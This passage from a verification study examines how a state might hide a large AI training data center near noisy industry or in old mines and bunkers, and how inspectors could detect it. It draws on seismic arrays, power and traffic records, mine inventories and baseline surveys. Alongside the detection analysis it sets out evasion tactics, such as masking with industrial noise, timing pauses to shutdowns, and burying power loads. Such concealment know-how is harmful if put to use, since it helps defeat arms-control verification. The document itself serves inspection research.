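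The tone of cooling machinery can shift in frequency by more than 1 percent. Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, recorded the main tone of such machinery at a research reactor in Tennessee during eight start-ups and shutdowns over 11 months. The frequency ranged from 21.14 to 21.40 Hz.

When a tone wanders, an inspector has to divide the recording into short pieces and average their power, which is much less efficient. If the example tone wandered within a band 0.025 Hz wide, each piece could usefully last about 40 seconds. The inspector would need roughly 62,500 pieces to reach parity, or 29 days of recording instead of three hours, and few industrial sites make the same amount of noise for that long.

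Tracking the grid's frequency removes the drift caused by the grid, but not the drift caused by motor slip. Overtones can help because they move in step with the main tone. If a motor slows by 1 percent, all the multiples of its shaft frequency fall by 1 percent too. Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues isolated the 21.4 Hz tone and its multiples and added their energy, which made the reactor's activity significantly easier to recognize when noise obscured the raw signal.

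### Machines of the same kind

Two transformers on the same grid both hum at exactly twice the grid frequency, so a sensor receives one combined tone that no length of recording can separate. If the hidden site's hum reaches the sensor at a tenth the amplitude of a nearby mill's, it changes the total by at most 10 percent, and it can weaken the tone if the two waves arrive out of step. The mill could cause a change of that size by switching some of its own equipment on or off.

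Motors are easier to tell apart in principle, since their slip differs slightly. But a large mill may have 200 similar motors with slips between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, which would put all their tones within a quarter of a hertz, about 0.001 Hz apart on average. Separating them would take more than ten minutes of recording, during which no motor's tone could drift by even 0.001 Hz. A few additional pumps could easily go unnoticed.

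A tone at 100 or 120 Hz therefore identifies very little on its own. Teague and colleagues describe the same problem at sea and conclude that a single passive sensor cannot resolve it. Checking that the source stays in one place helps at sea, because many of the other sources are ships. It helps less on land, because a mill's transformers don't move either. An inspector on land depends mainly on the source's exact position and a reliable list of what should be there.

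### Separating sources by position

An array can distinguish two machines that emit identical tones because their waves reach the sensors with different delays. To focus on one position, software shifts each recording by the delay expected from that position and adds the recordings. Waves from that position reinforce each other, while waves from elsewhere partly cancel.

Seismic wavelength, between 20 and 500 m in solid rock, limits how well an array can separate nearby sources. An array about as wide as its distance from the machines can separate two sources roughly one wavelength apart. At 25 Hz the wavelength is 200 m, so the array couldn't separate a hidden pump room from a mill's pumps 100 m away. At 100 Hz the wavelength is 50 m, so it could separate the two sites' transformers by position despite their identical frequencies. Happer and colleagues wanted researchers to demonstrate an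 accuracy better than 10 m with ordinary geophones.

A concealer could respond by putting the data center directly beneath the mill. The two sources would then differ only in depth, which arrays measure less reliably. But the mill's surface waves travel along the ground, while the data center's waves come up from below. In granite, a 25 Hz surface wave from the mill is about 108 m long. It would move two geophones 54 m apart, in line with the mill, in opposite directions, so adding their recordings would cancel it. A wave from a machine 600 m directly below the geophones would reach both within half a millisecond, so adding the recordings would double it. In practice, layers and cracks scatter the waves, and an inspector would need dozens of geophones to get a useful part of this benefit.

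The US Army has used the difference between deep and shallow vibration to find people digging under noisy bases. After detainees in Iraq nearly escaped through a tunnel, a team dug a test tunnel 7 m below a base camp and placed sensors at several depths. *Detecting Underground Penetration Attempts at Secure Facilities* (Tucker, McKenna and colleagues, 2007) reports that the team's software could automatically distinguish underground signals from surface signals with at least 90 percent confidence. At a smuggling tunnel under the border between Tijuana and San Diego, the digging signals were clearly visible even with many trucks idling near the sensors.

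*Utilizing Seismic/Acoustic Sensors to Protect Secure Facilities from Underground Intrusion*, by McKenna, Kelley and colleagues, describes the permanent system that followed. It had a deep and a shallow geophone every 12.5 m around the perimeter, plus microphones to help filter out vehicles, generators and helicopters. Trained analysts still compared each remaining signal with a library of known sounds. These results show that surface noise does little to mask digging with hand tools, which produces sharp knocks only a few meters from the sensors. A pump running steadily hundreds of meters down is much harder to distinguish from a generator on the surface.

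A buried optical fiber could supply the closely spaced sensors an array needs. Researchers have tried one at the Tennessee reactor, and *Monitoring a Nuclear Research Reactor with Traditional and Non-Traditional Vibration Measurements* notes that it might locate the sources of vibrations. But the fiber is more sensitive to its surroundings than ordinary sensors are, and it mixes airborne sound with ground vibration in a way nobody yet understands.

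### Stoppages, machine lists and power records

The simplest way to overcome masking is to record when the noisy industry shuts down. If a mill's noise falls to a tenth of its amplitude over a holiday, an inspector needs only a hundredth of the recording time. The signal from the unsprung pump would reach parity with the noise in under three hours instead of 12 days. Any tone that continues when the mill's declared machines are off also needs an explanation.

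A concealer who knows the date of a planned industrial shutdown can shut down the data center too. If a training run can restart from a saved copy, pausing it for a week loses only about 2 percent of a year's computing. Inspectors would therefore learn more from unplanned stoppages, such as strikes or breakdowns, but they would need sensors already in place to use them. An aluminum smelter offers few such opportunities because its molten metal starts to freeze within hours if the power fails.

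Weather can distort a comparison between a week when a mill is running and a week when it is closed. At the base camp in Iraq, 36 hours of rain made signals from the same sources 10 to 15 dB stronger, probably because water filled the gaps between the grains of soil. If the mill closed during a wet week, the rain could make a nearby data center seem louder.

If a declared machine list gives the speed, number of blades and location of every motor, inspectors can predict the main frequencies and look for tones that don't match any listed machine. The list would need regular updates, because repairs change the sound of a machine. At the Tennessee reactor, a noisy pump's vibration disappeared when staff replaced the pump, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022).

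Vibration isolation is less effective against power monitoring. Happer and colleagues suggest placing small sensors on or beside power lines. The current shows when equipment is running, and distortions in its waveform can reveal the type of equipment, such as rectifiers and switching gear. If a mill's supply normally carries 200 MW and still carries 150 MW during a shutdown, quiet pumps don't hide the remaining load. This check would miss a data center that generated its own electricity.

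All these records contain legitimate commercial secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to argue that the conflict between transparency and security is worst where legal and forbidden activities share a facility. A smelter with a data center underneath is such a facility, and its owner could refuse to hand over hourly power data for the same reasons as an honest competitor.

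### Listening to a research reactor

The most detailed tests of these ideas come from the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The reactor produces 85 MW of heat, about as much as an 80 MW data center, and gets rid of it through a cooling tower with large fans and pumps. Its nuclear reactions are silent, so the sensors record mainly the cooling machinery.

In *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismo-Acoustic Signatures*, researchers trained software on recordings from one station about 50 m from a reactor. The software recognized whether the reactor was on or off with 98 percent accuracy. Combining ground vibration and sound worked better than using either alone, and the vibration contributed more.

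Chai, Marcillo and Maceira (2023), in *Analysis of Seismoacoustic Data for the Operational Status of Two Nuclear Reactors*, then tested software that sorted the recordings into two groups without labeled examples. They compared the groups with the operating logs. They repeated the test at the 105 MW Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, with six stations spread over an area about 100 m across near the cooling tower.

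| Reactor and sensors | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, one station at about 50 m | On or off | 98% |
| Oak Ridge, one station at about 50 m | Transitions and power levels | About 66% |
| Oak Ridge, one station, no labeled examples | On or off | Over 99% |
| Idaho, one station, no labeled examples | On or off | 96.7% for on, 98.7% for off |
| Idaho, majority vote of six stations | On or off | 94.8% for on, 99.1% for off |

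Averaging over longer periods helped, as the theory predicts. At Oak Ridge the software worked well with averages of 15 minutes to an hour, but it recognized the "off" state poorly with five-minute averages. One of the six Idaho stations had so much local noise that none of the sorting methods worked well there, although a vote across all six stations was still reliable.

Surprisingly, the Idaho station in the table recorded less vibration between 5 and 50 Hz when the reactor was on, but more from 120 to 180 Hz and from 240 to 420 Hz. An inspector who assumed that vibration always increases with activity could have concluded from the low frequencies that the reactor was off when it was on, and vice versa.

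Other experiments picked out individual machines. *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* reports controlled tests of four fans and three pumps at Oak Ridge, in which faster fans produced more vibration and sound. The software in *An algorithmic approach to predicting mechanical draft cooling tower fan speeds* estimates the speeds of several fans running at once, using the frequency at which each fan's blades pass a fixed point and its motor's related frequency. If a mill declared its fans, an inspector could use a similar method to check their number and speeds.

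Microphones can also recognize deliveries. Cardenas, Krebs and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Acoustic Sensing for Monitoring A Reactor Facility*, used a smartphone to detect movements of the truck door at the Oak Ridge reactor building. The door produced a tone near 360 Hz for about 25 seconds, and the software found all six movements in a controlled test. On another day it reported 26 probable false detections within an hour, so the team recommended confirming the results with other sensors. Deliveries would be much harder to pick out at a mill with dozens of doors.

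These experiments make it plausible that an inspector could monitor the machinery at a known site with noisy surroundings, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could find an unknown data center under a mill. The reactors stop for regular outages, which gives the software an "off" state to compare with, but a hidden training cluster might run for months without stopping. The machines were also above ground and mostly within about 100 m of the sensors. Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues placed one smartphone 914 m away, and a reviewer described its data as very noisy in the published peer review. A data center under 300 m of rock would be farther from every surface sensor than the Oak Ridge cooling tower was from the stations that worked best.

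### Artillery practice and mine blasts

Happer and colleagues report that North Korea used nearby artillery practice to mask the seismic signals of its blasting while it dug tunnels under the demilitarized zone between it and South Korea. Artillery suits this purpose because it produces short, sharp shocks like those from blasting, and an army can choose when to fire. Happer and colleagues give no measurements of how well the masking worked.

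Artillery fire could hide the blasting for a data center in the same way, but it would need to continue for a long time. If each blast advanced the tunnel by 3 m, the 2.4 km entry tunnel in the section on depth would take about 800 blasts, each within a few seconds of artillery fire. Artillery would not hide a boring machine, which vibrates for hours at a time, or the finished site's pumps.

A working mine is a more natural cover because blasting is already part of its work. During the Cold War, seismologists worried that the Soviet Union could hide nuclear tests among its many mining blasts. *High-frequency observations of signals and noise near RSON* warns that these blasts would offer ample opportunity for concealment unless monitors could tell them apart from nuclear tests. An ordinary mine blast using 70 to 100 tons of explosive shakes the ground about as much as a one-kiloton nuclear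 test muffled by cavity decoupling.

Mines usually fire their charges in sequence, milliseconds apart, to break the rock efficiently and limit the shaking. These delays leave a pattern in the seismic recording. If the charges go off every 25 milliseconds, their waves reinforce each other at 40 Hz and its multiples. A nuclear explosion releases its energy all at once and has no such pattern. In a report on seismic signals from mining, the National Academies cite calculations showing that a single concentrated explosion can be detectable inside a large blast with delays, depending on its energy. They also describe matching waveforms to build a "fingerprint" of each mine, which would make an unusual blast easier to recognize.

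By 2012, the National Research Council considered mine masking and cavity decoupling the only ways to hide a nuclear test that deserved serious discussion, apart from testing below the detection limit. It judged that better monitoring had made evasion harder over the previous decade, and found that high-frequency recordings from closer stations make both methods easier to detect and identify. Such recordings should also make a hidden data center easier to detect and identify, because high-frequency vibration weakens less before reaching nearby sensors and an array can separate sources more finely at high frequencies.

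The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* describes 2025 research by Carmichael and colleagues that could lead experts to reconsider a 2012 conclusion that earthquakes cannot hide explosions. New instruments have recorded far more small earthquakes near North Korea's test sites than researchers had expected. Earthquakes offer a data center much less protection, because they are brief and its machines keep running after the shaking stops.

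Inspectors also use up visits checking ambiguous signals. A state could fire some of its mine blasts without the usual delays between charges, so that they resembled nuclear tests and drew inspectors to the wrong places. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismology could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Under a similar quota, a country with hundreds of mines and mills could produce many more suspicious tones than inspectors were allowed to investigate.

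Industrial noise that masks a data center can also help reveal it. Happer and colleagues point out that mining blasts and heavy machinery could supply waves for seismic imaging at no cost, although they thought this needed considerable research. Such imaging would help reveal the shape of the data center's halls.

### Cover for power, traffic and rock

Industry may be more useful for hiding a data center's power demand than its vibration. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 MWh to make one metric ton of metal, so a smelter that produces 250,000 tons a year draws about 400 MW. The smelter already has transmission lines, substations and rectifiers, which would look suspicious beside a hill with no visible industry.

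An inspector can compare this smelter's electricity use with its metal output. Adding a 150 MW data center would raise its apparent consumption to about 19 MWh per ton, well outside the normal range of roughly 13 to 15. A discrepancy of 1 MWh per ton, or 29 MW, would be much easier to blame on old equipment and would be nearly enough for Parshall's 32 MW training cluster. The operator could try to hide a larger load by overstating production, but the inspector could then check how much ore and metal passed through the gate.

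The traffic would be easier to hide. With eight chips per server and four servers per rack, 100,000 H100s fill about 3,100 racks, or around 160 truckloads at 20 racks each. The smelter sends out about 10,000 truckloads of metal a year at 25 tons each. Cooling pipes, transformers and building materials would add more deliveries, but a large industrial site regularly receives those too.

A working mine can also hide excavated rock. A mine that moves 10 million tons a year would handle the 135,000 metric tons of spoil from the example data hall in five days. Satellite images would show only one more layer on an existing heap, and observers could attribute much of the construction noise to the mine's machinery and ventilation. An abandoned mine would lack this ongoing activity.

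### More people who could notice

Hiding beside noisy industry brings a concealer into contact with people who have no reason to keep the secret. At an isolated military site, the concealer can select and vet everyone who enters. A mill or mine has its own workers, contractors, customers and power company, and many of them would notice a guarded tunnel or an unexplained cable. Any of them could report it, and that risk could outweigh the benefit of the extra noise.

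Mines are especially hard to run without accurate maps of what is underground, because planners need to know where every void is before they blast nearby. Safety regulators may ask for the same maps. Many deep mines also have networks of geophones to warn of rock bursts, in which stressed rock suddenly breaks. Such a network could pick up a data center's pumps from a few hundred meters away, without inspectors drilling a borehole. If the mine kept continuous recordings, inspectors could examine years of them after a tip-off.

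Homeowners near mines and quarries complain about blasting, as Pionen's neighbors did, and regulators or operators often put vibration sensors beside their houses. These sensors are usually too insensitive to detect a pump, but their records could show blasts that don't match the mine's declared work.

A state that owns the mine and controls its regulators can suppress some of this evidence, but it has to keep the business running for as long as it needs the cover. If a smelter closes because electricity has become too expensive, its power lines should carry little current, and a data center that keeps drawing power through them will be much easier to find.

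## Reusing existing mines, tunnels and bunkers

Someone hiding a data center in an existing mine or bunker avoids most of the digging and benefits from using a cavity that is already on maps. But they have to drain, ventilate and reinforce the site, and regulators, surveyors and former miners know about it.

### The evidence a new dig would produce

Reusing a mine avoids vibration from tunneling that is around 30,000 times stronger than that of an unsprung pump in the finished site. The 1 MW tunnel boring machine that Happer and colleagues describe moved the ground 50 m above it by several microns. One micron at 10 Hz corresponds to a velocity of about 63 µm/s, hundreds of times the ambient vibration between 10 and 100 Hz on even the noisiest ground in their range. At the same distance in granite, the unsprung pump from the section on vibration isolation would produce only about 2 nm/s.

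A new tunnel in soft ground also lowers the surface. Tunnelers remove more ground than the tunnel occupies, typically about 10 percent more for pipeline tunnels, and the gap slowly moves upward, leaving a trough 5 to 10 times as wide as the tunnel. For the 4.25 m English tunnel described earlier, the trough would be 21 to 43 m wide. The radar satellite that mapped ground movement after an earthquake near Landers, California, registered one full cycle of phase for every 28 mm of movement, so the 8 cm of settlement over the English tunnel would appear as nearly three cycles.

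In mining districts, even a new dig can escape notice, because one more patch of sinking ground would hardly stand out. 康, 王 and colleagues (2026) report in *矿山立体空间能源化、低碳化利用研究*, a study of how China could reuse its mines, that by the end of 2018 mining had left about 8,400 square kilometers of sunken or cracked land, and that waste heaps, tailings and mine buildings covered another 13,000.

### What moving in still reveals

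Disused mines often flood once their owners stop pumping. Lifting 100 liters of water a second from 500 m, close to the average depth of a Chinese coal mine, takes about 0.5 MW before losses in the pump. Draining a mine that held a million cubic meters of water at that rate would take almost four months, even if no more water flowed in. The pumps would then have to remove the inflow for as long as the data center ran.

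A concealer also has to dispose of that water. *Abandoned Hardrock Mines*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes old tunnels that drain acidic water full of heavy metals into streams. In the United States, anyone running a cleanup project at such a tunnel needs a permit and has to meet water quality standards. Releasing the water untreated could stain a stream or kill its fish, while treating it would require a plant that the concealer would also have to explain.

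A flooded mine can also cool a data center on dry ground nearby. *Repurposing abandoned mine lands for cooling data centers* (2026) calculates that one mine pool could absorb at least 9.5 MW of heat from air-cooled servers or 30.6 MW from liquid-cooled ones. Liquid-cooled chips tolerate warmer coolant, so each liter of mine water can carry away more heat. The higher figure nearly matches Parshall's 32 MW cluster. The study's statewide analysis found 160 abandoned mine sites with large enough pools.

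Before bringing in servers, crews would have to make the roof safe, usually by removing loose rock and drilling in steel bolts. With one bolt every 1.5 m in each direction, the roof of a hall 500 m long and 10 m wide needs about 2,200 holes. Drilling them is much quieter than boring a tunnel, but it could take weeks. GAO lists carbon monoxide and methane among the hazards of abandoned mines, so the crews would also need fans to supply fresh air before any computers were running.

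An operator who hides a data center in an existing mine, tunnel or bunker cannot erase what people already know about the site. Owners' plans, geological surveys and old topographic maps may survive in several archives, some of them abroad. Former miners know which chambers are dry and which entrances are still open.

### How many mines and bunkers there are

The United States had 12,568 working mines in fiscal 2025, according to MSHA, the federal mine safety agency. Most are open pits, which have no rock overhead to conceal a data center. *Active mining operations, 2023*, from the federal workplace safety institute NIOSH, counts 6,198 sand and gravel operations and 4,286 stone operations among 12,616 mines. Many coal mines are also on the surface. Pennsylvania DEP, the state's environmental agency, lists 24 underground bituminous coal mines with production in 2025 and 75 surface mines.

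Those 24 mines nevertheless removed about 25.6 million cubic meters of coal that year. At that rate, they dug out the volume of the 50,000-cubic-meter example hall every 17 hours.

Counts of abandoned mines depend heavily on what officials count. GAO counts "features", which include openings, buildings and waste piles. A single mine may have dozens, and one site in Colorado has at least 48. Colorado counts only potentially hazardous features and estimates it has 23,000. Its officials said including shallow prospecting pits would raise the total to hundreds of thousands.

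China has nearly 4,300 coal mines and more than 30,000 other mines, according to 康 and colleagues. They estimate that Chinese mining has created 126 billion cubic meters of space below ground level, enough for about 2.5 million example halls. This volume is a poor guide to the number of usable rooms because they calculated it mainly from production statistics and included open pits. 智通財經 (2025), a Chinese financial news service, reported that 1,567 working underground metal and nonmetal mines were connected to the national safety monitoring system, about 5 percent of the country's non-coal mines.

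The number of closed mines is growing. *关废矿山(地)热能开发与储用*, an article by 褚, 田 and 李 about heat from disused mines, reports that China closed about 7,100 coal mines between 2011 and 2015 and 5,500 in the next five years. It also reports that France closed its last underground coal mine in 2004, Britain in 2015 and Germany in 2018.

| Place | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Working mines, surface and underground, fiscal 2025 | 12,568 |
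| United States | Abandoned hardrock features in four federal databases, May 2019 | 140,652 |
| United States | The same, with estimated unrecorded features | At least 533,652 |
| China | Coal mines | Nearly 4,300 |
| China | Other mines | Over 30,000 |
| China | Working underground mines other than coal, December 2025 | 1,567 |
| China | Coal mines closed from 2011 to 2020 | About 12,600 |
| China | Closed coal mines, forecast for 2030 | 15,000 |
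| World | Disused mines of all kinds | Over 1 million |

Surplus military bunkers are harder to count because governments keep many of their locations secret. In 1999, Happer and colleagues put the number of underground installations worldwide in the hundreds, but they meant active weapons plants and command posts. Small shelters like Pionen would add many more. Most of these shelters would be too small for a large cluster, although they might hold a few megawatts of equipment.

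### One occupied mine among 10,000

Suppose a country has 10,000 known voids, and one of them holds an undeclared data center. An inspector has a test that always recognizes the data center but also gives a false alarm at 1 percent of the other sites. Testing every void would produce one true find and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

1 / (1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 1/101

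or about 1 percent. With the seven inspections a year that the United States wanted in 1963, visiting all 101 sites would take more than 14 years. In two years, the length of Parshall's training run, inspectors would have about a 14 percent chance of reaching the right one.

A second test with the same error rate would leave only about one false alarm if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. That condition is hard to meet in a mine, because a drainage pump can trigger both a vibration sensor and a magnetic sensor, and would also account for a live power cable. If such pumps caused half of the first test's 100 false alarms, about 50 would remain after the second test.

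A survey that detects only voids would give a positive result at all 10,000 sites, so it would not change the odds that any one of them hides a data center. The inspector has to learn what is inside, which Sepp thought might be harder than finding an underground site. In 1999, American inspectors who visited Kumchang-ri, a suspected nuclear site in North Korea, found empty tunnels.

Shortening the list of voids would help more than slightly improving the sensor. If only 500 of the 10,000 voids were dry, large and accessible enough for a data center, the same test would give about five false alarms, and inspectors could check every alarm with one year's seven inspections.

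### Which mines would suit a data center

Sepp's advice for military builders is a reasonable guide to suitable rock. Sepp recommends a dry, nearly horizontal layer at least 100 feet (30 m) thick that can support itself without a lining, and names limestone and granite as good choices. The 16-foot entry tunnels in Sepp's designs are big enough for nearly all construction equipment, because the equipment has to fit under 15-foot bridges.

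Coal mines are the most numerous candidates in China but among the least suitable. The surrounding rock is often weak, and methane can explode. According to 康 and colleagues, a mine producing 10 million metric tons a year leaves about 1.2 million cubic meters of worked-out space annually, 24 times the volume of the example hall. But miners often let the roof collapse behind them, so little of that space may be fit for servers. The main tunnels last longer but are narrow. At the 47 Chinese coal mines deeper than 1,000 m, the rock would also be at least 25°C warmer than near the surface.

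Salt is very dry and almost leakproof, and a Ukrainian hospital treats people with respiratory disease in a salt mine 300 m underground. China has more than 2,000 salt caverns, but they are much less practical than mines. Operators make such caverns by pumping water down a borehole to dissolve the salt, so bringing in a server rack would require sinking a shaft.

The table compares typical sites, although individual mines vary widely.

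| Type of site | Rock | Water | Rooms | Access | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limestone or dolomite mine | Often supports itself | Dry under clay, wet where cracked | Wide and regular | Often by road | Usually little |
| Metal mine | Usually hard and stable | Often enters through cracks | Irregular, sometimes large | Shaft or ramp | Usually little |
| Salt mine | Airtight, but slowly closes in | Very dry unless water breaks in | Large | Usually a shaft | Occasional pockets |
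| Dissolved salt cavern | Airtight, but slowly closes in | Full of brine or stored gas | Very large | Borehole | Depends on use |
| Coal mine | Often weak | Often floods after closure | Narrow tunnels, collapsed workings | Shaft or slope | Methane |
| Military bunker | Reinforced | Usually drained | Often small | By road or on foot | Usually none |

Delicate equipment can operate at great depth. A Canadian physics laboratory occupies about 30,000 cubic meters of space in a mine, under 2,000 m of rock. But at that depth every rack, transformer and pipe has to come down a shaft, so someone hiding a data center would still prefer a shallower mine with a road into it.

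### Intacture, a data center in a working mine

The closest commercial example of this choice is Intacture, in the Val di Non in northern Italy. The mine around it still produces dolomite, a rock used in construction, and a fruit consortium stores apples in the same mountain. Gpi, one of the project's shareholders, gives Intacture's power as 6 MW at full load in its press statement *Dal PNRR un primato europeo* (2026).

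Sources disagree about the depth of the Trentino data center. The University of Trento, which owns 49 percent of the company behind it, gives 300 m, while Gpi gives about 100 m. Il Post's *In Trentino hanno messo un data center dentro una montagna* (2026) gives a range of 40 to 100 m. Gpi also says that a vertical shaft 40 m deep connects the offices on the surface to the server halls, so the shortest path to the surface can't be much longer than 40 m. Using 300 m instead of 40 m would underestimate the gravity signal of a compact void about 56-fold.

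Miners dug Intacture's galleries to order rather than converting old chambers, and had removed 63,000 cubic meters of rock by the end of 2024. The rock went to other uses instead of onto a spoil heap, so from outside the site would have looked like an ordinary working dolomite mine. A working mine can therefore provide a new void in the shape the customer wants, with almost none of the usual surface evidence of excavation.

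It is also hard to check such a project from the amount of rock removed, as the published figures show. Two galleries are in use, each about 170 m long, 12 m wide and 7 m high, and Il Post reports that five more of the same length are ready. Seven full-size galleries would take up about 100,000 cubic meters, but Gpi reports 63,000. The five spare galleries may be narrower or lower, or ordinary mining may have already opened some of them. An inspector comparing a mine's output with its plans would have to resolve many discrepancies like this one.

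The opening date was a poor guide to when computing would begin. The Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Il vicepresidente Spinelli con il presidente di CINECA in visita* (2026) announced the end of the main works on April 3. At the official opening in June, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intacture* described the site as fully operational. But in mid-October, Il Post found that workers were still finishing the installation and the first customers were due within weeks. Electricity use would be a much more accurate sign of when the servers started working.

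Intacture is tiny by AI standards. Gpi says the site's AI cluster can reach about 200 petaflops (200 million billion operations a second), roughly the output of 50 to 100 H100s. The seven galleries have about 14,000 square meters of floor, nearly three times what Parshall's 20,000-chip cluster would need, but that cluster would draw more than five times Intacture's full power. Intacture's first phase alone took 54.4 km of cable and 3.1 km of pipe. If cable length scaled with power, a 150 MW site would need about 1,360 km of cable, though thicker cables and larger equipment would reduce the total.

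### Plans for China's closed coal mines

China's closed mines could provide far more space, but the main proposals are for energy and storage. 康 and colleagues describe five uses, which do not include data centers: energy production; energy storage; reserves of oil, gas and water; ecological restoration; and a group that includes laboratories, hospitals and tourism.

Bai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *地下数据中心的全球实践与发展展望*, propose policies for new and converted underground data centers in China. A state-owned construction company funded their review, so builders may see a market. These are proposals, not a state program for putting data centers in closed coal mines.

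Energy storage in mines could help hide a data center's power use. One project in Jiangsu province would use an old open pit and an underground iron mine as the upper and lower reservoirs of a 1,400 MW hydroelectric plant. The plant would pump water uphill when electricity is plentiful and release it later to generate power. If it pumped at full power for eight hours a day and returned 78 percent of the energy, a hidden 150 MW data center would lower its apparent efficiency to about 59 percent. A 32 MW cluster would lower it only to 73 percent, which the operator could blame on worn machinery.

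### Declared inventories and baseline surveys

An agreement could make void detection useful again by requiring each party to declare every underground space above a certain size. An undeclared void above that size would then be a violation whatever it contained, so a gravity or seismic survey could produce evidence by itself. If the limit were low enough to include every prospecting pit, honest omissions would swamp inspectors. A limit of several thousand cubic meters would exclude most of these pits and still cover a hall for 20,000 chips.

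Governments already hold some of the necessary records. The Fujian Provincial Government's list of coal mines due to close in 2025, *福建省 2025 年拟关闭退出煤矿名单*, gives each mine's owner, capacity and boundary coordinates. For one mine, it also gives the permitted digging range, 350 to 850 m above sea level. An inspector could use this to see where the owner was allowed to dig, but would need the mine's own plans to find the actual tunnels.

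Even a willing government may struggle to compile a complete inventory of its old mines. US agencies began compiling theirs in the 1980s and 1990s from historic maps and mine records. By 2019, their databases listed about 89,000 features as hazardous or possibly hazardous, but staff had confirmed only 7,802 of the hazards on site. Kang and colleagues call for a national Chinese database of each space's ownership, coordinates, size and hazards, and recommend checking mines with satellites and underground robots. If China builds this database for energy planning, inspectors could ask to use it.

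A baseline survey records the condition of declared sites before the agreement takes effect. Repeating a gravity survey at the same points removes the effect of the local geology, which is the same both times. If each survey has an error of 10 µGal, the difference between them has an error of about 14 µGal. A new 50,000 cubic meter chamber 100 m down would change gravity by 90 µGal and show up clearly. Draining a flooded chamber of that size would change it by 33 µGal, because water has less than half the density of rock.

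Filling a dry chamber with computers would barely change the local gravity. At 32 chips per rack, 20,000 H100s fill 625 racks. If each rack weighed a metric ton, together they would change gravity by about 0.4 µGal at a distance of 100 m, far below the survey's error. Even ten times that weight, to allow for cooling equipment and transformers, would be undetectable. The baseline therefore also needs photographs, laser scans of the interior, and records of vibration and power use.

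Timing is the main weakness of a baseline survey. Intacture was completed just over two years after its company was founded, so a state that expected a treaty could have a site running before the first survey. The survey would then record the site's pumps and power lines as part of the normal background. Archived satellite images can partly solve this by showing when roads, cables and buildings appeared, but inspectors would still have to go inside during the baseline survey.

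### Entrances and short-notice visits

Once inspectors know that a mine is empty, they can concentrate on what goes in. Tamper-evident seals would suit disused mines, which nobody should need to enter regularly. Agencies already fill, cap or gate dangerous openings, so a locked gate doesn't show that a mine has stayed empty unless inspectors control the seal. At working mines, cameras and vehicle scales could record deliveries. But the 625 racks would arrive in only about 31 truckloads, so a camera that failed for a week could miss them all.

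Monitoring works only if inspectors know every usable entrance, and large mines often have several. Happer and colleagues proposed using imaging radar to find adits, the horizontal tunnels that lead into a mine. A pulse that travels down a tunnel and bounces back arrives later than one reflected from the hillside, so the tunnel normally appears as a faint smear. Software that corrects for the delay can turn the smear into a bright spot. They had tested the idea only in a computer simulation, and a metal door would probably reflect the pulse before it entered the tunnel.

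Inspectors can then visit at short notice to check the seals and the declarations. If they chose seven of 10,000 mines at random each year, their chance of visiting the occupied one would be 0.07 percent. If they chose from 101 sites with alarms, including the occupied one, the chance would rise to about 7 percent. A broken seal, an unexplained power line or a tip from a former miner could raise it much further.

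The host might remove the chips before the inspectors arrived, but stripping out the rest of a data center would take much longer. Heavy cables, cooling pipes, transformers and hundreds of fresh rock bolts would be hard to explain in a mine that was supposed to be empty. Inspectors could compare the walls with the baseline laser scan to look for new partitions.

Coal mines make this harder, because miners routinely wall off worked-out areas to contain methane. A host could refuse to open such a wall on safety grounds and might well be right. Inspectors could drill a small hole through the wall and insert a gas sensor and a camera. They could also ask for records from the safety monitoring system, which in China include workers' positions underground. The host would have to explain any records of people regularly working behind the wall.

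## Power, heat and air: what rock cover cannot hide

An old mine provides space to hide a data center, but electricity still has to come in and heat still has to go out. A 150 MW site turns almost all the power it draws into heat at any depth, and water or air has to carry nearly all of that heat to the surface.

### Moving 150 MW out of a mountain

The heat that a flow of water or air removes is

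P = C × F × ΔT

where F is the flow in cubic meters per second, ΔT is the temperature rise, and C is the heat needed to warm one cubic meter by 1°C. For water, C is 4.18 megajoules. If the water warms by 10°C, removing 150 MW takes 3.6 cubic meters a second, which a single pipe 1.5 m across can carry at about 2 m/s. Letting the water warm by 20°C would halve the flow but make the discharge hotter.

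A cubic meter of air carries about 3,500 times less heat than a cubic meter of water. Air that warms by 15°C would have to flow at about 8,300 cubic meters a second. At 10 m/s, the outgoing air would need 830 square meters of opening, equal to four tunnels the size of Lefdal's streets, and the incoming air would need as much again. With the same warming and air speed, Pionen's 0.8 MW needs only about 4 square meters, which helps explain why one old shaft was enough.

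Moving so much air would also take about 6 MW of fan power, assuming 70 percent efficiency and a resistance of 500 pascals, which is plausible for long tunnels. Big, slow fans vibrate at the low frequencies that springs isolate worst, so air cooling would make the site easier to detect with geophones too.

The heat has to leave almost as fast as the computers produce it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern AI rack draws over 100 kW, about ten times as much as an ordinary one. If cooling stopped in the 50,000 cubic meter example hall and all the heat from a 32 MW cluster went into the air, the air would warm by about half a degree every second.

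### Can the rock absorb the heat?

There is plenty of rock. A cube 470 m on each side could hold a year's heat from a 150 MW site while warming by only 20°C. But heat moves through rock very slowly. If a flat wall stays ΔT warmer than the original rock for a time t, the heat that each square meter absorbs is

E = 2ΔT √(kSt / π)

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity and S is the heat that warms one cubic meter of it by 1°C. Typical values for hard rock are 3 W per meter per degree for k and 2.3 megajoules for S. With a wall 20°C warmer than the rock, each square meter absorbs about 330 megajoules in a year, an average of 10.6 W.

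A 150 MW site would therefore need about 14 square kilometers of wall, or 12 to 15 across the usual range of hard rocks. That is 300 to 375 km of tunnel 10 m wide and 10 m high, counting the floor and roof as wall. The surfaces of the 500 m example hall would absorb only about 0.2 MW.

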